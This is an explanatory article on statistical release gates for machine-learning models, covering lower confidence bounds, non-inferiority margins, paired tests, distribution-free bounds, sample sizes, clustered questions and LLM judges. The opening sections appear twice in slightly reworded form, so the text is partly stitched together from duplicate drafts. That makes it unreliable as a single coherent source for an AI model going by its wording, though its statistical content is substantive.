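# Statistical Release Gates for Machine-Learning Models and Policies

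## What does a release gate promise?

A release gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that uses test evidence to decide whether a new version of a machine-learning system should replace the old one. Developers use gates for advertising systems, clinical prediction models, language models and other systems that they update repeatedly and where a bad update could do harm. A pessimistic gate allows a release only if a deliberately low estimate of the new version's gain clears a set threshold. Statisticians call this estimate a *lower confidence bound*, a number computed from data by a method that overshoots the true value with at most a chosen probability, often 5%.

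Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers customer questions. The current version, the *incumbent*, answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly. Engineers have trained a new version, the *candidate*, and frozen it before the test. It answers 812 correctly, and the company must decide whether to ship it. The test questions are a sample from the larger population of questions that customers will ask. The company cares about the *true gain*, D, which is the candidate's expected score minus the incumbent's over that population. The test gives only an estimate of D, here 1.2 percentage points. If one version is right and the other wrong on about a tenth of the questions, the standard error of the estimate (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) is about one point. The data are therefore consistent with a true gain of 3 points or with a small loss.

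Small tests can mislead badly. A marketing study published in 2023 reported that rounding the corners of website buttons raised the click-through rate by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the comparison on three websites with between 1.9 and 2.8 million users each. They measured lifts of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically distinguishable from zero. The original result had passed the usual test of significance, but with so few visits only a greatly exaggerated estimate could have passed, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse.

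A team can make two kinds of error. A *false release* occurs when it releases a candidate that does not meet the requirement behind the gate. A *delayed improvement* occurs when it holds back a candidate that is truly better and loses the benefit until more evidence comes in. The *error level*, α, is the largest probability of false release that the gate allows. *Power* is the probability that a candidate of a given true quality passes, so it is higher for a candidate that is ten points better than for one that is half a point better. Power matters as well as α, because a team could satisfy any α by never releasing anything. The *tolerance*, ε, is the largest drop against the incumbent that the gate accepts, and is zero if the team will accept no drop.

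### Three rules for the same data

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) describes three release rules that look similar but behave very differently. Here, D̂ is the estimated gain, σ is its standard error, and z is a positive multiplier, equal to 1.645 when α is 5% and the errors follow a normal distribution.

- Point estimate: release if D̂ ≥ −ε.
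- No detected harm: release if D̂ + zσ ≥ −ε, that is, unless even an optimistic reading of the data falls below the tolerance.
- Lower bound: release if D̂ − zσ ≥ −ε, that is, only if a pessimistic reading still clears it.

Engineers do use the simple point-estimate rule. *OmniPilot* (2026) describes a tool that predicts how fast language models will run on a cluster of mixed graphics processors. A refitted prediction model replaces the incumbent if its error is no more than half a percentage point higher and it was trained on at least as much data. In the recorded promotion cycle, the dataset grew from 447 to 460 rows and the error rose from 5.89% to 6.19%, which is within the tolerance. The rule does not estimate how much of that rise was noise, or whether the true rise was smaller or larger than half a point.

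The no-detected-harm rule, under which a team ships if it finds no statistically significant regression, is the more tempting mistake because it includes a statistical test. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that in medical trials a result can be non-significant because the sample was too small. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains more generally to biologists that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it.

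Zhang and colleagues compare the two rules on a harmful candidate with a true gain of −0.20, a tolerance of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10. Under the no-detected-harm rule, the candidate passes if its estimated gain is at least −0.05 − 0.1645, or about −0.21. This threshold is below the true gain, so the candidate passes with probability 0.558. The lower-bound rule requires an estimate of at least −0.05 + 0.1645, or about +0.11. This is more than three standard errors above the true gain, so the candidate passes with probability 0.00083.

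The table also uses the same normal model for noisier data, with a standard error of 0.20, and for a good candidate, with a true gain of +0.20.

| Probability of release | Harmful (D = −0.20), σ = 0.10 | Harmful, σ = 0.20 | Good (D = +0.20), σ = 0.10 | Good, σ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 6.7% | 22.7% | 99.4% | 89.4% |
| No detected harm | 55.8% | 81.5% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
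| Lower bound | 0.08% | 0.8% | 80.4% | 34.6% |

More noise lowers the estimate needed to pass the no-detected-harm rule and raises the estimate needed to pass the lower-bound rule. When σ doubles, the no-detected-harm rule adds a larger allowance to the estimate, and the harmful candidate passes four times in five. The lower-bound rule subtracts the larger allowance, and the good candidate passes only about a third of the time. The extra noise also makes the harmful candidate slightly more likely to pass the lower-bound rule, but never more than 5% of the time, however poor the data. With no useful data at all, the no-detected-harm rule would pass any candidate 95% of the time, so a team that wanted to ship could improve its chances by testing less. Under the lower-bound rule, a team that tests too little has more of its own good candidates rejected, and it seems right to me that the team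 should bear that consequence.

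## What does a release gate promise?

A release gate is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding from test evidence whether to put a changed machine-learning system into service or keep the old version. Developers use such gates for advertising systems, clinical prediction models, language models and other systems that they update repeatedly and where a bad update does harm. Under a pessimistic gate, they release a new version only if a deliberately low estimate of its gain clears a set threshold. Statisticians call this estimate a *lower confidence bound*. It is computed from data by a method whose result exceeds the true value with at most a chosen probability, often 5%.

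Suppose a company runs a chatbot for customer questions. The version in use, the *incumbent*, answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly. Engineers have trained a new version, the *candidate*, and frozen it before the test. It answers 812 correctly, and the company must decide whether to ship it. The thousand questions are a sample from the population of questions that customers will ask. The company cares about the *true gain*, D, which is the candidate's expected score minus the incumbent's over that whole population. The test gives only an estimate of D, here 1.2 percentage points. If exactly one version is right on about a tenth of the questions, the standard error of the estimate (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) is about one point. The data are therefore consistent with a true gain of 3 points or with a small loss.

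Small tests can greatly exaggerate an effect. A marketing study published in 2023 reported that rounding the corners of website buttons raised the click-through rate by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the comparison on three websites with between 1.9 and 2.8 million users each. They measured lifts of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. The original result was statistically significant, but with so few visits only a greatly exaggerated estimate could have been, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse.

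A team can release a candidate that does not meet the requirement behind the gate, which is a *false release*, or hold back a truly better candidate until more evidence comes in, which is a *delayed improvement*. The *error level*, α, is the largest probability of false release that the gate allows. *Power* is the probability that a candidate of a given true quality passes, so it is higher for a candidate that is ten points better than for one that is half a point better. Both numbers matter because a team could satisfy any α by never releasing anything. The team must also set the *tolerance*, ε, which is the largest drop against the incumbent that the gate accepts and can be zero.

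### Three rules for the same data

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) sets out three release rules that look alike but behave very differently. D̂ denotes the estimated gain, σ its standard error, and z a positive multiplier, which is 1.645 when α is 5% and the errors are normally distributed.

- Point estimate: release if D̂ ≥ −ε.
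- No detected harm: release if D̂ + zσ ≥ −ε, that is, unless even an optimistic reading of the data falls below the tolerance.
- Lower bound: release if D̂ − zσ ≥ −ε, that is, only if a pessimistic reading still clears it.

The point-estimate rule is simple, and engineers use it. *OmniPilot* (2026) describes a tool that predicts how fast language models will run on a cluster of mixed graphics processors. A refitted prediction model replaces the incumbent if its error is no more than half a percentage point higher and it had at least as much training data. In the one promotion cycle on record, the dataset grew from 447 to 460 rows and the error rose from 5.89% to 6.19%, which is within the tolerance. But the rule makes no allowance for noise, and the true rise may have been zero or more than half a point.

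The no-detected-harm rule is a more tempting mistake because it uses a statistical test. The team looks for a significant regression, finds none and ships. But a test can be non-significant simply because the sample was too small, as *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out for medical studies. Halsey (2025) likewise explains to biologists, in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it.

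Zhang and colleagues compare the two rules on a harmful candidate whose true gain is −0.20, against a tolerance of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.10. Under the no-detected-harm rule, the candidate passes if its estimated gain is at least −0.05 − 0.1645, or about −0.21. This threshold is below the true gain, so the candidate passes with probability 0.558. Under the lower-bound rule, the estimate must be at least −0.05 + 0.1645, or about +0.11. This threshold is more than three standard errors above the true gain, so the candidate passes with probability 0.00083.

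The table also shows results under the same normal model for noisier data (a standard error of 0.20) and for a better candidate (a true gain of +0.20).

| Probability of release | Harmful (D = −0.20), σ = 0.10 | Harmful, σ = 0.20 | Good (D = +0.20), σ = 0.10 | Good, σ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 6.7% | 22.7% | 99.4% | 89.4% |
| No detected harm | 55.8% | 81.5% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
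| Lower bound | 0.08% | 0.8% | 80.4% | 34.6% |

The no-detected-harm rule adds an allowance for noise to the estimate and the lower-bound rule subtracts one, so noisier data lowers the estimate needed to pass the first rule and raises the estimate needed to pass the second. When σ doubles, the harmful candidate passes the no-detected-harm rule four times in five, while the good candidate passes the lower-bound rule only about a third of the time. The extra noise also makes the harmful candidate slightly more likely to pass the lower-bound rule, but its chance stays below 5% however poor the data. With data so noisy as to be useless, the no-detected-harm rule would pass almost any candidate about 95% of the time. A team that wanted to ship could therefore improve its chances under that rule by testing less, whereas under the lower-bound rule, testing less would make its good candidates less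 likely to pass.

The choice of rule also matters for harmful candidates that are not as bad as −0.20. Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate with a true loss of 0.022, just over the tolerance of 0.02, and tested it on 512 examples in each of 20,000 trials. The point-estimate rule released it in 41% of trials and the no-detected-harm rule in 93%. An exact version of the lower-bound rule released it in 2.9%, against a target of 5%.

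### Improvement, or no serious loss

For the chatbot, the estimate of 1.2 points and the standard error of one point give a lower bound of about −0.4. If the company requires a true gain above zero, the candidate fails. If the company would accept a loss of one point, say because the new version is much cheaper to run, the candidate passes on the same data. Statisticians call the claim that D is above 0 *superiority* and the claim that D is above −ε *non-inferiority*, with ε as the non-inferiority margin.

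Drug regulators test the two claims with the same confidence interval. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a new treatment is superior if the whole two-sided 95% confidence interval for its advantage lies above zero, and non-inferior if the whole interval lies above minus the margin. Either way, the probability of a false conclusion is 2.5%, because it can happen only when the interval's lower end is too high.

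A treatment can count as non-inferior even when the data show that it is worse than the old one. *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations* examined 182 comparisons from non-inferiority trials. The new treatment was superior in 28 and counted as non-inferior in 113. In three more, it counted as non-inferior although it was statistically significantly worse, because the whole interval lay below zero but above minus the margin. When a release passes a gate with a positive tolerance, the team has certified a limit on how much worse it can be and should not announce the result as an improvement.

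Some teams require improvement on the tasks that training targeted and tolerate a small loss elsewhere. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a language model that trains on exercises it has proposed itself, with a gate before each new version. On the new material, the candidate must beat the incumbent in a one-sided test at α = 5%. Its accuracy may drop by at most 5 percentage points on the test sets of earlier releases and by at most 2 on a frozen set of general tasks. As described, these caps apply to measured accuracy, so they are point-estimate checks and give weaker statistical protection on the old tasks than the test gives on the new ones.

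Non-inferiority testing has another weakness, which a larger sample does not fix. A trial that is poorly run or enrolls unsuitable patients can make two treatments look more alike than they are. The European Medicines Agency warns that this raises the chance of falsely claiming non-inferiority, but not of falsely claiming superiority. The equivalent in machine learning would be a test so easy that both versions score near the top. A candidate that is worse on hard questions would show almost no loss on this test, and a tight lower bound on the score difference would fall within the tolerance, so the candidate would pass.

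Much of the reasoning behind release gates comes from medicine. Non-inferiority trials compare a new drug with an established one, often because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. In a 2005 guideline, the European Medicines Agency told sponsors to fix the margin in the trial protocol and to require the entire confidence interval to lie on the acceptable side of that margin. In the United States, the FDA issued a draft guidance in 2010 and the final version, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, in 2016. *Through the looking glass* traces much of the draft's philosophy to the worry that two drugs might show no difference because neither works. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) brought a form of the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act. The user picks a performance floor and an error level, and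 the algorithm returns either a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) or the message "No Solution Found". A later tutorial, *Advanced Topics*, states one such guarantee relative to the solution already in use: the probability of returning a replacement that makes an undesirable outcome more frequent is at most the chosen error level.

### What the error level bounds

With α at 5%, a gate of this kind guarantees that the whole procedure has at most a 5% chance of ending in a false release, whatever the candidate's true quality. Zhang and colleagues note that this is "not a bound conditional on an upgrade being released". The guarantee covers only the scores, user groups and population that the team specified beforehand. It does not cover individual answers, untested groups or later changes in what users ask.

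The guarantee is conditional on a candidate being no better than the incumbent, so it does not limit the share of releases that bring no gain. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are truly better than the incumbent and the other 90 have no effect. The gate certifies improvement at α = 5% and has 64% power for the 10 better candidates. On average, 6.4 of the better candidates and 4.5 of the others pass, so about 41% of the 10.9 releases bring no gain. The guarantee still holds, because each useless candidate had a 5% chance of passing. If none of the 100 had any effect, about five would still pass, and none of those releases would bring a gain.

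These false releases do little harm. The chance of a false release is greatest for a candidate with no effect, which sits exactly at the threshold. A candidate that is worse than the incumbent passes less often, and one that is much worse hardly ever passes. In the example, the team mostly wastes the effort of switching and wrongly counts four in ten of its releases as progress.

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, derive the general formula from Bayes' rule. If a share π of all candidates has no effect, the share of passing candidates that are false improvements is απ / (απ + power × (1 − π)). They apply it to published success rates of online experiments, assuming 80% power and a 2.5% chance (α) that a useless change passes as an improvement. At Microsoft, where about a third of ideas succeeded, 5.9% of apparent successes would be false. At a success rate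 of 10%, the figure they give for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, 22% would be false, and lowering the power to 20% would raise that to 53%. They describe the success rates as ballpark numbers. Still, it is clear that low power both delays improvements and makes the releases that do happen less trustworthy.

Even people who sell testing software confuse the two quantities. Kohavi and colleagues quote the vendor Optimizely as writing in its documentation that a 90% significance threshold means a 10% error rate. In their 2015 paper, Thomas and colleagues guarded against a related mistake by noting that calling a policy safe expresses a belief based on the observed data, not a property of the policy itself.

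The share of false releases can also come out far below α. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured this share on five collections of prediction tasks by scoring every accepted update on data reserved from the start. When the rule was to accept any positive gain on the validation data, between 12.5% and 25.6% of accepted updates brought no improvement. False updates were more common among small gains, making up 38% to 64% of the updates that gained half a point or less in validation, compared with at most 4% of those that gained more than two points. Sunaryono's own gate accepts an update only if the 5% quantile of its gain, estimated by resampling the data, exceeds half a point. With this gate, no more than 1.7% of accepted updates were false in any collection.

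That result is much lower than the 41% in the 100-candidate example because the gate received better candidates and applied a margin. In Sunaryono's synthetic collection, 1,049 of 1,400 proposed updates were real improvements that passed the lenient rule, so at least 74.9% of the candidates were good to begin with. The half-point margin also removed many of the doubtful ones. A team whose ideas mostly fail can't expect 1.7% from the same settings. The 5% in that gate is also not an error level in the strict sense, since Sunaryono describes the quantile as a decision statistic and not a confidence bound.

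Sunaryono's gate also delayed real improvements. Of the updates that truly gained more than half a point and that the lenient rule accepted, it kept between 34% and 80%, depending on the collection. On the eleven new datasets, it accepted 24.9 worthwhile updates per 100 decisions, compared with 59.5 under the lenient rule. A looser gate holds back fewer improvements. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated releases of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, and compared a point-estimate rule with a gate that promotes a candidate if the computed probability of a relevant regression is under 40%. The point-estimate rule promoted truly better candidates in 76.7% to 99.8% of cases, and the statistical gate in 71.5% to 99.4%. The difference is probably small mostly because a 40% limit is much more lenient than a lower bound at α = 5%.

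## How is the lower bound computed, and how much data does it need?

Statisticians have several ways of setting the allowance for noise that the lower-bound rule subtracts from the estimated gain, and the choice can decide whether a candidate ships. The methods are easiest to compare when a team can run both models on the same fresh questions. (A team with only old logs has to reweight them, which adds further noise.)

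Suppose the candidate model for the chatbot had answered 820 of the 1,000 questions correctly, and the incumbent 800. Both models were right on 760 questions and both were wrong on 140. Only the candidate was right on 60, and only the incumbent on 40. The estimated gain is 2 percentage points, and the company requires evidence at α = 5% that the true gain is above zero.

The calculations assume that the questions are independent random draws from the population, and that the team froze both models and fixed the number of questions, n, before the test. If the team checks the result repeatedly as answers come in, or tries many candidates on the same questions, the error level no longer holds unless the team corrects for this.

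### Pairing

A team could treat the two accuracies as if they came from separate tests. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.80 × 0.20/1,000 + 0.82 × 0.18/1,000), or 1.75 points. Multiplying by 1.645 gives an allowance of 2.9 points. Subtracting that from the 2-point difference gives a lower bound of −0.9 points, so the candidate fails.

A paired analysis uses the difference on each question, which is +1 on 60 questions, −1 on 40 and 0 on the other 900. The variance of these differences is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right, minus the square of the gain, or 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996. The standard error is √(0.0996/1,000), or 1.00 point. The lower bound is therefore 2.0 − 1.6, or about +0.4, and the candidate passes.

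Pairing helps because some questions are hard for both models. An unlucky draw of hard questions lowers both scores but has little effect on the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance of the two models' scores. In the example, the scores have a correlation of 0.68, so pairing removes about two-thirds of the variance. An unpaired analysis would need a test set about three times as large to get the same precision.

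### Five ways to set the allowance

The **normal bound** is D̂ − zs/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent differences is approximately normal. Student's t version replaces z = 1.645 with a slightly larger multiplier because the team estimates the standard deviation from the data. At n = 1,000 the multiplier is 1.646, and the bound is still +0.4.

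For the **bootstrap**, the team draws 1,000 questions at random from its own 1,000, with replacement, and computes the gain on that sample. It repeats this a few thousand times and uses the 5th percentile of the results as the lower bound, which is again about +0.4. The bootstrap doesn't assume that the average is normally distributed, but it can only resample outcomes that appeared in the test.

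**Hoeffding's bound** needs neither a normal average nor a large sample. It requires only that every difference lie in a known range of width w:

D̂ − w√(ln(1/α)/(2n))

Scores between 0 and 1 give differences between −1 and +1, so w = 2. Zhang and colleagues note that the range must follow from the scoring rule, since the smallest and largest differences in the data may not be the extremes of the population. In the example, the allowance is 7.7 points, which is 4.7 times the normal allowance, and the bound is −5.7. A factor of about 3.2 comes from the variance, because the formula must allow for the models disagreeing on every question. The other factor of 1.5 comes from a multiplier that must hold for any distribution, not just the normal one. Pairing gives no benefit here, since the formula does not use the observed variance.

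The **empirical Bernstein bound** also holds for any distribution on a known range, but it does use the observed variance:

D̂ − s√(2 ln(2/α)/n) − 7w ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1))

The first allowance resembles the normal one with a larger multiplier, and comes to 2.7 points. The second covers the possibility that the sample missed rare, large differences and so made s too small. It comes to 1.7 points, and the two together give a bound of −2.4. The second allowance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so it matters much less in large tests. Thomas and colleagues use a variant for logged data that caps very large values.

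The **exact binomial test** ignores the 900 questions on which the models tie. If the true gain is zero or negative, each of the other 100 questions is at most 50% likely to favor the candidate. The probability of 60 or more wins is then at most 0.028, the probability of 60 or more heads in 100 flips of a fair coin. This is below 5%, so the candidate passes. The calculation involves no approximation. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this test in a system that may adopt a change to itself only with statistical evidence of improvement. In a short image-classification run, the system adopted one new version and rejected the next.

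The exact test does not extend easily to a positive tolerance, because the win rate it tests against would then depend on the true rate of disagreement, which the team does not know. With a tolerance of one percentage point, a candidate exactly at the limit would win 45% of the disagreements if the models disagreed on 10% of questions, but only 25% if they disagreed on 2%.

The last column of the table gives the smallest test size at which the same observed rates, 6% and 4%, would be enough to pass.

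| Method | Allowance | Lower bound | Result | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or t, paired | 1.6 points | +0.4 | pass | 670 |
| Bootstrap, paired | 1.6 points | +0.4 | pass | 670 |
| Exact binomial | none | p = 0.028 | pass | 800 |
| Normal, unpaired | 2.9 points | −0.9 | fail | 2,100 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 4.4 points | −2.4 | fail | 3,300 |
| Hoeffding | 7.7 points | −5.7 | fail | 15,000 |

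### When the tighter bounds go wrong

The normal bound and the bootstrap need less data because they assume that the sample represents the population, which is often untrue in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of single models and found that nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time at n = 100. When a model gets every question right, the normal interval has zero width.

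Paired tests have a similar problem when the models rarely disagree. Suppose a candidate wins three questions out of 100, loses none and ties the rest. The normal lower bound is +0.2 points, so the candidate passes. But if two equally accurate models disagreed on three questions, the candidate would win all three one time in eight, so the exact test does not pass the candidate. The error is smaller when averaged over many tests. If the models are equally accurate and disagree on 4% of questions, the normal gate passes the candidate about 6% of the time, against a target of 5%.

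Rare, severe losses are more dangerous. With graded scores, a candidate might gain 0.01 on nearly every question but lose a full point on one in 80, which makes its true average gain slightly negative. A test of 100 questions has a 28% chance of including none of the severe losses. Every observed difference is then +0.01 and the standard deviation is zero, so the normal bound and the bootstrap both give +0.01 and the candidate passes. The empirical Bernstein bound would still subtract 0.17 to allow for losses that might be missing from the sample.

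Thomas and colleagues tested the methods on data with the opposite skew, in which rare values are very high. In 100,000 trials at each sample size, their distribution-free bound never exceeded the true mean, although they had allowed it to do so 5% of the time. The t bound was too cautious with small samples, but its error rate approached 5% as the sample grew. A bootstrap with a correction for skewness had an error rate near 5% throughout. They call an algorithm "semi-safe" if it relies on the t bound or the bootstrap, because for some distributions the error rate can exceed the chosen level.

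For right-or-wrong scores and a zero tolerance, the exact test seems the best default, since it loses little power and needs no approximation. The t bound is reasonable for graded scores on a thousand or more questions if no single question can matter much. Where one failure can outweigh hundreds of small gains, a team needs a distribution-free bound or a separate limit on severe failures. Hoeffding's bound is valid but too conservative when models mostly agree. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, it allowed the false release of a slightly harmful candidate in only 0.36% of trials, compared with 2.9% for the exact test.

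### How many examples a gate needs

The 670 examples in the table are too few to plan on. If the true gain is 2 points, the estimate will fall below 2 about half the time, and the candidate will then fail. The team has to choose an n large enough for a good candidate to pass with high probability.

Under the normal approximation, the estimate varies around the true gain D with standard error σ, and the candidate passes if the estimate exceeds 1.645σ. So

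power = Φ(D/σ − 1.645),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With D at 2 points and σ at 1.00, power is Φ(0.36), or 64%. A candidate that is truly 2 points better than the incumbent therefore fails this test more than a third of the time. At a true gain of 1 point, power is only 26%.

Solving for the sample size gives

n = (z_α + z_β)² v / D²,

where v is the variance of a single difference, z_α is 1.645, and z_β is 1.282 for 90% power or 0.842 for 80%. If the gate has a tolerance, D + ε replaces D in the denominator and in the power formula. For a 2-point gain and 90% power, n is 8.56 × 0.0996/0.0004, or about 2,100. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the requirement, and halving the rate of disagreement roughly halves it.

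| Examples for 90% power | Models disagree on 5% | on 10% | on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gain of 1 point | 4,300 | 8,600 | 17,100 |
| True gain of 2 points | 1,100 | 2,100 | 4,300 |
| True gain of 5 points | 160 | 330 | 680 |

Distribution-free bounds need far more data than the normal approximation. Wu and colleagues give a sample size that guarantees a chosen power for Hoeffding's bound, whatever the distribution of the differences. For a 2-point gain and 90% power, it is about 53,000. With 10% disagreement, about 20,000 would be enough in practice, still nearly ten times as many as the normal approximation needs.

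Miller gives the same kind of formula for language-model tests and calculates that, under plausible assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power requires 969 questions. He uses a two-sided test at the 5% level. A release gate only has to test for improvement, so a one-sided test at the same level would require about 760 questions.

The 10% disagreement in the chatbot example is somewhat favorable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of language models and found, as a rule of thumb for many benchmarks, that the variance of the paired difference is about p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy. At 80% accuracy that is 0.16. With this variance the chatbot's lower bound would be just below zero, and 90% power would take about 3,400 questions. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used software benchmark, has only 500 tasks. By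 the same rule, a gate that used all of them would have 90% power only for gains of about 5 points or more.

A gate can block every release if it has too little data. Zhang and colleagues also tried their gate on a public set of handwritten digits, and the gate kept the incumbent model in every run. The test sets were too small to certify a gain, even in an experiment where the new models were more accurate on average.

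### Related questions

If questions come in groups, such as several about the same passage or several generated from one template, a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent questions. If each group has m questions and the correlation between scores within a group is ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent questions. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, and dividing n by it gives the effective sample size.

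Suppose the chatbot's 1,000 questions came from 100 templates with ten variants each. If the paired differences had a within-template correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 2.8 and the effective sample size about 360. The lower bound would fall from +0.4 to −0.7. A correlation of 0.054 would be enough to fail the candidate.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly scored the same model on samples of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of grade-school math problems from templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when each sample used 100 templates and 9.2 points when it used ten templates with ten variants of each. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals stayed about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

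The effect is weaker when the groups are more varied. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 software repositories, and Qiu found that the repository typically accounts for only about 3% of the variance in outcomes. But 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only as much information as about 26 tasks drawn at random. These results are for single models' scores. Pairing removes some of the difficulty that questions in a group share, so differences within a group may be less correlated than scores. A team should estimate this correlation from its own earlier comparisons.

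The usual remedy is a clustered standard error. The team adds up the deviations from the mean within each group before squaring them, so that deviations in the same direction accumulate. On results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error by a factor of 1.9 on a math test that repeats each question in several languages, and by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The effective sample on DROP is therefore only about one-ninth of the number of questions.

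Clustering works poorly when there are only a few groups, because the data then contain little information about how groups differ. Qiu tried a bootstrap that resamples whole repositories. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. When the ordinary interval was instead widened by a design effect estimated from other systems' earlier results, it contained the true score 94% or 95% of the time. On the math problems, the same correction worked for ordinary accuracy but not for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, for which the interval contained the true score as little as 76% of the time.

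### Repeated answers

Language models usually generate answers with some randomness, so the same model can get a question right once and wrong the next time. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise from generation but not the noise from the choice of questions. With K answers per question from each model, the variance of the difference is ω² + τ²/K, where ω² comes from the questions and τ² from the randomness in both models' answers.

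Suppose 0.06 of the chatbot's variance of 0.0996 comes from generation. Averaging five answers per question would reduce the variance to 0.0396 + 0.06/5, or 0.0516, and the number of questions needed for 90% power would fall from about 2,100 to 1,100. Each additional answer would reduce the variance by less, because it can't fall below 0.0396.

Wang found that generation noise is typically larger than question noise in paired comparisons, so averaging several answers per question often helps. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy need to differ by 11 points for a significant result in an unpaired test with one answer per problem. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

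It is a mistake to treat five answers to each of 1,000 questions as 5,000 independent examples. In the example, doing so would give a standard error of 0.45 points when the true one is 0.72. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers clustered standard errors to avoid this mistake. A team could also remove the randomness by lowering the model's sampling temperature, but Miller advises against it. The change can alter the model's accuracy, and it can turn noise that averaging would have removed into noise that averaging cannot remove. A simpler objection for a release gate is that customers will use the model at its normal temperature.

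### Model judges

Many tests have no answer key, so teams use another language model, called a judge, to grade the answers. The judge's errors add noise and also bias the score, and adding more questions does not remove the bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge by two rates: q₁, the share of correct answers that it accepts, and q₀, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A model with true accuracy θ then has an expected score of (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

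With q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 70%, true accuracies of 80% and 82% become expected scores of 78.0% and 79.2%, so the 2-point gain shrinks to 1.2 points. If the judge's errors are independent from answer to answer, they also make the two models appear to disagree on 26% of questions instead of 10%. Together, these two effects reduce the power of the chatbot's gate from 64% to 18%.

A gate that requires a gain above zero still keeps its error level in this case, because the judge shrinks the difference without changing its sign. But a gate with a tolerance can exceed its error level, because a true loss of 1.5 points would appear as a loss of 0.9, within a one-point tolerance. With enough data, the harmful candidate would almost certainly pass.

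Even a zero-tolerance gate fails if the judge treats the two models differently. Suppose both have a true accuracy of 80%, but the candidate writes more persuasively, and the judge accepts 40% of its wrong answers and 30% of the incumbent's. The candidate gains 2 points on the test with no true improvement, and testing on more questions makes the false release more likely.

Lee and colleagues correct the bias by having people grade a calibration sample, from which they estimate q₀ and q₁. They then compute θ as (p̂ + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1), where p̂ is the raw score, and widen the interval to reflect the uncertainty in both rates. This can take more human labels than using no judge at all. For a model with 80% accuracy and the judge above, their variance formula implies that a standard error of one percentage point takes more than 3,000 human labels, even with unlimited judged answers. Having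 people grade a random sample of answers directly would take 1,600.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, reach a similar conclusion for gates that require a failure rate below a fixed limit. They translate the limit into the failure rate the judge would report, then make that threshold stricter to allow for errors in the calibration. They derive the conditions, including a good enough judge, under which this has more power than a test on the human labels alone. With 100 human labels and 10,000 judged answers, every practical method they tried had clearly less power than an ideal test given the judge's true error rates.

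The choice of judge is another source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analyzed 141 items from a safety benchmark with three judges. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the result, their disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. In this and a second application, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included these sources of variance. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes over 94% of the variance to differences between judges.

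These shares describe absolute scores and probably overstate the problem for a paired gate. If the same judge grades both models, its general harshness largely cancels out in the difference between their scores. A preference for one model's style does not cancel out, so checking whether the gain holds up under several judges is still worthwhile. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, likewise recommends explicit statistical models that divide a benchmark's variance among its sources.

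### A fixed target in place of an incumbent

When a team has no incumbent, or cares more about meeting a required standard than about improvement, the gate compares the lower bound on a single system's success rate with a fixed target. Pairing no longer applies, and a system can pass even if it is worse than the one it replaces.

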